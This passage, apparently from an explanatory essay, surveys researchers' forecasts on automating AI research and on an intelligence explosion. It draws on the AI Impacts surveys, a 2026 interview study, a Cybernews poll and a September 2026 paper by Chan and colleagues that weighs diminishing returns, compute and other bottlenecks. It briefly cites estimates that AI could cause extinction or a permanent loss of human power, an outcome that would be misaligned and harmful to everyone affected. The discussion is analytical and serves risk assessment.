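Other respondents estimated that people would be able to automate every occupation by 2098. The two questions sound almost the same, but the answers are 56 years apart, nearly three times the whole shift since 2016, so researchers evidently don't have a settled forecast. The direction of change is more informative than any one date, because the organisers repeated the question and the predicted dates were earlier each time. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2024. The sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

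AI Impacts has also asked researchers directly about the intelligence explosion. Its question describes AI systems that do nearly all research and development, and a feedback loop that makes technical progress more than ten times as fast within five years. In both 2016 and 2023, about half of the respondents gave this argument at least roughly even odds of being right. They were far less sceptical than the 2009 panel, although the survey reached many more people and described the scenario more exactly. The share barely changed between the two years even though respondents came to expect capable machines much sooner, so researchers seem to treat their arrival and the explosion as separate questions.

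*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025 and lasting 40 to 60 minutes each. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks of AI. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were at universities, where people were more sceptical about explosive growth. Those at the companies may know more, since they see unreleased models, or they may be influenced by their employers' enthusiasm, and the interviews can't show which. The 25 are not a representative sample of the field, because 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part and the interviewers looked for people who had already written or thought about the subject.

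In October 2026 the news site Cybernews put similar questions to 103 people who had published on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, 26.2 percent said AI capable of recursive self-improvement already existed, and three people (2.9 percent) said it never would. The poll defined such a system as one that helps to create a better version of itself, which can carry on with little human involvement. Claude and AlphaEvolve already qualify if helping is enough, but probably don't if the process must also need little human involvement. So the respondents may have disagreed more about the definition than about the facts.

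### The researchers' paper of September 2026

In September 2026, Horvitz and 21 co-authors published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which argues that an explosion is possible and that governments should urgently prepare for one. His co-authors include Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto, who also served on the 2009 panel. The panel never published its members' individual views, so it isn't known whether McIlraith or Horvitz has changed position, although Horvitz helped write the sentence about overall scepticism.

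Unlike the panel, Chan and colleagues give their reasons. They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading company's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, where it now employs thousands. The paper then goes through what might hold such a workforce back:

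- **Diminishing returns.** The paper applies the same test as Forethought's, with r for the number of times software doubles in quality when research effort doubles. An explosion needs r above 1, and estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed there and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.
- **Computing power and data.** If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited data available suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion. Nobody knows whether they do.
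- **Tasks that resist automation.** A few of these could hold up everything else, and nobody has good data on which they will be.
- **Waiting.** Training a leading model can take three months or more, however clever its designers are.

Hanson raised the first of these in 1998. The paper has better evidence on it than anyone had then, but describes that evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed. An r of 1.2 is also close enough to 1 that a modest error could change the answer. The paper concludes that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to start an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

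Unlike a poll, the paper gives the views only of people who chose to sign it, and several of them work for companies that gain customers and investors when people believe AI is about to become extremely powerful. But the signatories also ask for inspectors inside those companies and possible limits on how fast AI may advance, requests that are hard to explain as advertising. They want companies to report how much of their research AI systems do and how they divide their spending among staff, experiments and AI labour. Outsiders could use those figures to estimate r themselves instead of relying on insiders.
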